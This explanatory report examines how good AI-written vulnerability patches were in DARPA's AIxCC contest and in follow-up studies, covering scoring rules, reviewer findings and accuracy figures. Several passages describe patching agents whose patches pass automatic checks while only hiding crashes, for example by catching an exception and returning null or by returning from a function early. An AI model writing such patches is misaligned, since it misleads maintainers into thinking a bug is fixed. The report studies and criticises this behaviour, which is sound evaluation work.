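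After the final, DARPA funded part of the finalists' work on real vulnerabilities. It set aside $1.4 million for those who found and fixed vulnerabilities in important software, with up to $200,000 per team and $10,000 per project. It reviewed the teams' proposals and tracked how they dealt with maintainers, which the contest's scoring could not measure. Cybersecurity Dive reports that when the program ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux, SQLite and the data store Redis, and DARPA had paid out $830,000.

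The figure of 83 can't be traced to a DARPA publication. Cybersecurity Dive interviewed Carney but doesn't attribute the number to him or to a document, and doesn't break it down by severity or say how many bugs maintainers confirmed. The payout comes to exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which is also the maximum per project. This could be a coincidence, or 83 could be the number of awards, with several teams earning one for the same project. The 83 also can't be added to the teams' own totals, because some vulnerabilities are probably in both counts. FuzzingBrain and Team Atlanta alone report 87, so some of theirs must fall outside DARPA's program.

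## How good the AI-written patches were

The systems patched about half of the real bugs they found in the 2025 final. Nobody has published a separate study of those patches, so most of the evidence on quality comes from patches for planted bugs.

### Patches for the real bugs

AIxCC's results slides from August 2025 show patches for 11 real bugs, all in Java. The systems apparently patched all but one of the Java bugs in DARPA's first count and none of the C bugs. Zhang and colleagues counted more real bugs, 25, and report patches for 12 of them. The systems did better with planted bugs, patching 43 of the 54 they found.

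No source explains the gap between the two languages. The Java bugs mostly used up memory or stack space, which a length check or a nesting limit will often prevent. The right fix for an integer overflow or a memory leak in C may depend more on the surrounding code, but this is a guess.

Three of the 11 patches came without a PoV. The rules allowed this, and the systems of Theori, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse deliberately patched some suspected flaws that they had not managed to trigger. Systems could also fix untriggered flaws by luck, as when three systems fixed some of the near-identical overflows planted in shadowsocks-libev without triggering them.

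The best-documented success is in PDFBox. The pages of a PDF form a tree, and a page can inherit settings from the node above it. If a malformed file made a node its own ancestor, PDFBox followed the loop until it ran out of stack space. Atlantis's patch makes PDFBox record the nodes it visits and stop when it reaches one again. *PATCHISLAND* (Kim, Min and colleagues, 2026), which describes Team Atlanta's patching system, reports that the fix in PDFBox's own code matches this patch except for one blank line.

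Someone suggested that fix to PDFBox after Atlantis had written its patch, while the organizers were still evaluating the results. Kim and colleagues can't say whether the suggestion came from their system. The timing and the near-identical code make that likely, although keeping track of visited nodes is the standard fix for this kind of loop. No such comparison is possible for the other real bugs from the final.

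No source shows how many of the AI-written patches maintainers merged, rewrote or ignored. Trail of Bits keeps a public tally of 466 fixes merged and 213 still open, but it covers bugs from a later bug-finding initiative, not the contest.

### How the systems and the organizers tested patches

All seven finalists used roughly the same loop. A language model receives the crash report and searches the project's code for the cause. It writes a change, and the system builds the patched program, reruns the PoV to see whether the crash is gone, and usually runs the project's own tests. If a step fails, the model tries again with the error output. The system then tries to discard patches that duplicate earlier ones and submits the rest. Each patch took 45 minutes on average, according to AIxCC's slides.

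Atlantis ran several patching agents on each bug and took the first patch that passed. Team Atlanta's *Ensembles of Agents for Robust and Effective Automated Patching* describes eight agents, in ten configurations, spread over four machines. On each machine, the team tended to put its more reliable agents first. Some of the others were fast but prone to removing a function or returning from it early, which stops a crash without fixing the bug.

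The organizers' checks were stricter than the systems' own. Under the rules for the final (AIxCC 2025), the organizers applied each patch to the original code, built the program and ran the functional tests. After the deadline, they ran the patched program on every PoV for the same bug, including those from rival teams and any they had written themselves. In the rules' example, a bug has five PoVs, four from three teams and one from the organizers, and a patch that stops only four of the five crashes earns nothing. In the semifinal, a patch had to stop only one PoV.

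The rules also banned "superman" defenses, such as fixing a double-free bug (releasing the same memory twice) by never releasing any memory. Reviewers looked at the patches again after the round.

Passing the automatic checks doesn't prove a patch is correct. The PoVs are only a few inputs, and a slightly different one may still trigger the bug. The tests cover only behavior that somebody thought to test. Kim and colleagues therefore call a patch that passes "plausible", and call it "correct" only if a person has examined it and found that it fixes the cause of the bug.

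The automatic checks were probably weaker for real bugs, because the organizers could not prepare a PoV or a targeted test for a bug they didn't know about. If only one team had triggered such a bug, that team's patch had to stop only the crashes the team had found.

### What reviewers found when they read the patches

Kim and colleagues' review of the patches that their own system, Atlantis, submitted in the final is the closest thing to a quality check on patches for real bugs. Atlantis submitted 42 patches. One of the 28 for planted bugs was wrong, compared with ten of the 14 for bugs that nobody had planted on purpose, including the patch in the first example below. Kim and colleagues blame the lack of functional tests for the bugs that weren't planted.

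It isn't clear how many of the 14 concerned real bugs, because the reviewers' "unintended" bugs also include accidental side effects of planting bugs. The reviewers say Atlantis found only two real bugs. That is hard to reconcile with Team Atlanta's award for finding the most, since FuzzingBrain's team claims six. The organizers credited Atlantis with 43 distinct bugs, and the reviewers could match only 33 to planted ones. The other ten may well have been real, in which case many of the wrong patches were for real bugs too.

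The organizers accepted 31 of the 42 patches, the same number that the reviewers judged correct. If these were the same 31 patches, the published totals of patched real bugs count only patches that passed review and leave out the ten bad ones. The totals would then be a poor measure of how often a system's first answer was right.

The larger review, by Zhang and colleagues, covers only planted bugs. Outside the contest, they ran two patching agents on its 63 planted bugs. One was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the other was MultiRetrieval, a fairly simple agent that was one of Atlantis's eight patching agents. Both used a language model from early 2025. Experts read the patches that passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%) as semantically incorrect, meaning the patch left the cause of the bug in place or changed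 the program's intended behavior.

These rates are much higher than the one in 28 that Kim and colleagues report for planted bugs. Atlantis could choose among several agents and patched only bugs it had triggered, which were probably easier on average. The two groups of reviewers may also have applied different standards.

Three examples show how a patch can pass and still be wrong.

One of Atlantis's patches stopped a crash without fixing the parsing fault behind it. A Java program passed data to Gson, a library that reads the JSON text format, and Gson raised an exception after trying to read outside an array. The patch catches the exception and returns null, Java's marker for a missing object, so the rest of the program gets nothing where it expected data. Kim and colleagues count this as a failure because the cause lies inside Gson. That is a little harsh if Gson was an outside dependency,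 since the project could not then have fixed it in its own code, but a clear error message would have been better than returning null. Team Atlanta had tried to prevent such patches by instructing at least one agent not to catch "too broad exceptions", but this patch catches only one specific type.

The agents only partly fixed planted dangling-pointer bugs in systemd and the photo-metadata library libexif. A dangling pointer holds the address of memory that the program has already released. The fault was in a shared memory-handling function, but the agents cleared the pointer in the calling code, where the crash occurred. This stopped the PoV, but other code that calls the function could still trigger the fault.

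One patch changed the behavior of Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archives, while fixing a planted bug. Archives can contain symbolic links, small files that point to other files, and the bug allowed a malicious link to lead outside the folder where the user was unpacking the archive. The program should have checked where each link led and otherwise left it alone. The patch instead rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one", as absolute paths on the current machine. This blocks the attack, but legitimate links will break when someone moves the folder, a problem that no functional test covered.

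Other patches introduced new bugs. One for systemd removed a call that frees memory, which caused a memory leak. Some Wireshark patches relied on the length stated in a network packet, which an attacker can set to anything.

### What the finalists' accuracy figures measure

Zhang and colleagues also give a patch accuracy for each finalist. The numbers of accepted patches in this table are calculated from those percentages and include patches for both planted and real bugs.

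| Team | Patches counted | Accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 31 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 19 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 20 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | 60 | 14 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 3 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | 3 | 1 | 33.3% |

The scoring rules make these figures doubtful evidence of semantic correctness, though Zhang and colleagues discuss them as such. A patch counted as inaccurate if it failed to apply or build, if it didn't stop the crashes, or if it was redundant because the scorers had chosen another of the team's patches for the same bug. Some redundant patches are probably still in the figures. Zhang and colleagues say their counts exclude duplicates, but they also suggest that Theori and FuzzingBrain scored badly partly because their systems generated patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly.

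Team Atlanta's numbers are inconclusive. The team submitted 42 patches, five more than the table includes. The missing five could be duplicates, or patches that failed only the functional tests, which the rules ignored. If all 42 counted, the team's accuracy would be 74%.

Under the rules, a correct patch would also have counted as inaccurate if no team had triggered the bug it fixed. Theori and FuzzingBrain both submitted patches without PoVs and may have lost a little accuracy this way. Most of their failures came in bursts on one or two challenges, so their low accuracy percentages do not mean that a typical patch from either system was wrong.

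The contest also punished inaccuracy lightly. It multiplied a team's points on each challenge by 1 − (1 − r)⁴, where r is the share of the team's submissions that were accurate. A team with half its submissions wrong kept 94% of its points. A correct patch was worth up to six points and a proof of vulnerability (PoV) only up to two, so teams had an incentive to submit patches that might be wrong. Even so, Theori would have placed second without its penalties. Volunteer maintainers have to read every patch, so a source that is wrong half the time would be a much greater burden on them than the formula suggests.

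### Results with newer models

After the contest, Kim and colleagues tested PatchIsland, the patching part of Atlantis, on 92 planted bugs that the organizers had released. Using models from 2025, it produced passing patches for 84 (91%). Nobody checked by hand how many of these patches were correct. The MultiRetrieval agent alone also reached 84 over five runs, but experts in Zhang and colleagues' test had rejected almost half of its passing patches.

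*Prism* (2026), a paper on another of Team Atlanta's agents, reports fixes for 77 of the same number of AIxCC bugs. The agent did less well on bugs where the place to fix was not in the stack trace, the list of functions running when the program crashed. It fixed 13 of 21 such bugs (62%).

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reports a test that is more informative because reviewers checked every patch by hand. Members of the team gave the 63 planted bugs to ten combinations of coding agent and model, all current in February 2026, which produced 630 patches. Each agent received the code, the crashing input and the crash log, and had up to three attempts per bug.

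The best combinations of model and agent software correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 bugs (71%), compared with 33 (52%) for Claude Code with the early-2025 model. About 20% of the best combinations' passing patches were still wrong, down from 38%. The weakest combination fixed about 36 bugs, and roughly 40% of its passing patches were wrong. The choice of model mattered more than the choice of agent software. Each combination ran only once, so differences of a few patches mean little.

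A common mistake in this test was a loose check on how much memory a program could reserve. Some agents compared the requested size with the amount of data left in the file, which still let huge requests through. Several of the real Java bugs were out-of-memory errors, and a patch like this could easily look like a complete fix for them.

Team Atlanta also had a model compare several agents' passing patches for the same bug and pick the best, without telling it which were correct. This method usually matched or beat the best single agent, and three candidates were generally enough. The team thinks a clean repair stands out next to one that only hides the crash.

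Stronger models have appeared since February 2026, so the error rate is probably lower now. But in September, some patches that passed the checks were still incorrect. Checking patches only against the crashing input overstated success by a factor of 1.83 on average in a benchmark that Shen and colleagues published that month, as summarized in *PatchBench* (Vaughan, 2026).

### Whether a flawed patch is still useful

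A maintainer can benefit from a patch without merging it, because a wrong fix in the right function may save much of the time it takes to find the fault. Team Atlanta's 2026 review partly supports this. It sorted 145 semantically incorrect patches by type of mistake, with some patches in more than one group. Of these, 55 dealt with the bug but changed or broke other behavior, and 28 targeted the right defect with too weak a check. Both kinds would have led a maintainer to roughly the right place.

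In another 38 cases, the patch stopped the crash without fixing its cause, and a maintainer who followed it might have looked in the wrong part of the code. These patches are also the most dangerous to merge, because once the crash stops, people assume the bug is fixed.

Carney told The Record, in *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025* (2025), that finding a bug may help a system patch it where other ways of generating code struggle. Zhang and colleagues counted 16 planted bugs that at least one contest system fixed but neither of their two test agents did. That gives Carney's argument only limited support, because the test agents also received the crashing inputs, and they fixed nine bugs that no contest system did.

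Better checking seems to make patches more accurate. Zhang and colleagues note that the more accurate systems tended to test each patch against several PoVs, fuzz the patched program, or have a language model review failed attempts. Shellphish's system fuzzed each patched program for five minutes, and all 11 of its counted patches were accepted. But Theori's system tested patches against every PoV it had and still scored 31.7%. Nobody has measured what each check contributes. Shellphish's strictness may also have reduced the number of patches it had accepted, since all four teams that finished above it had more.
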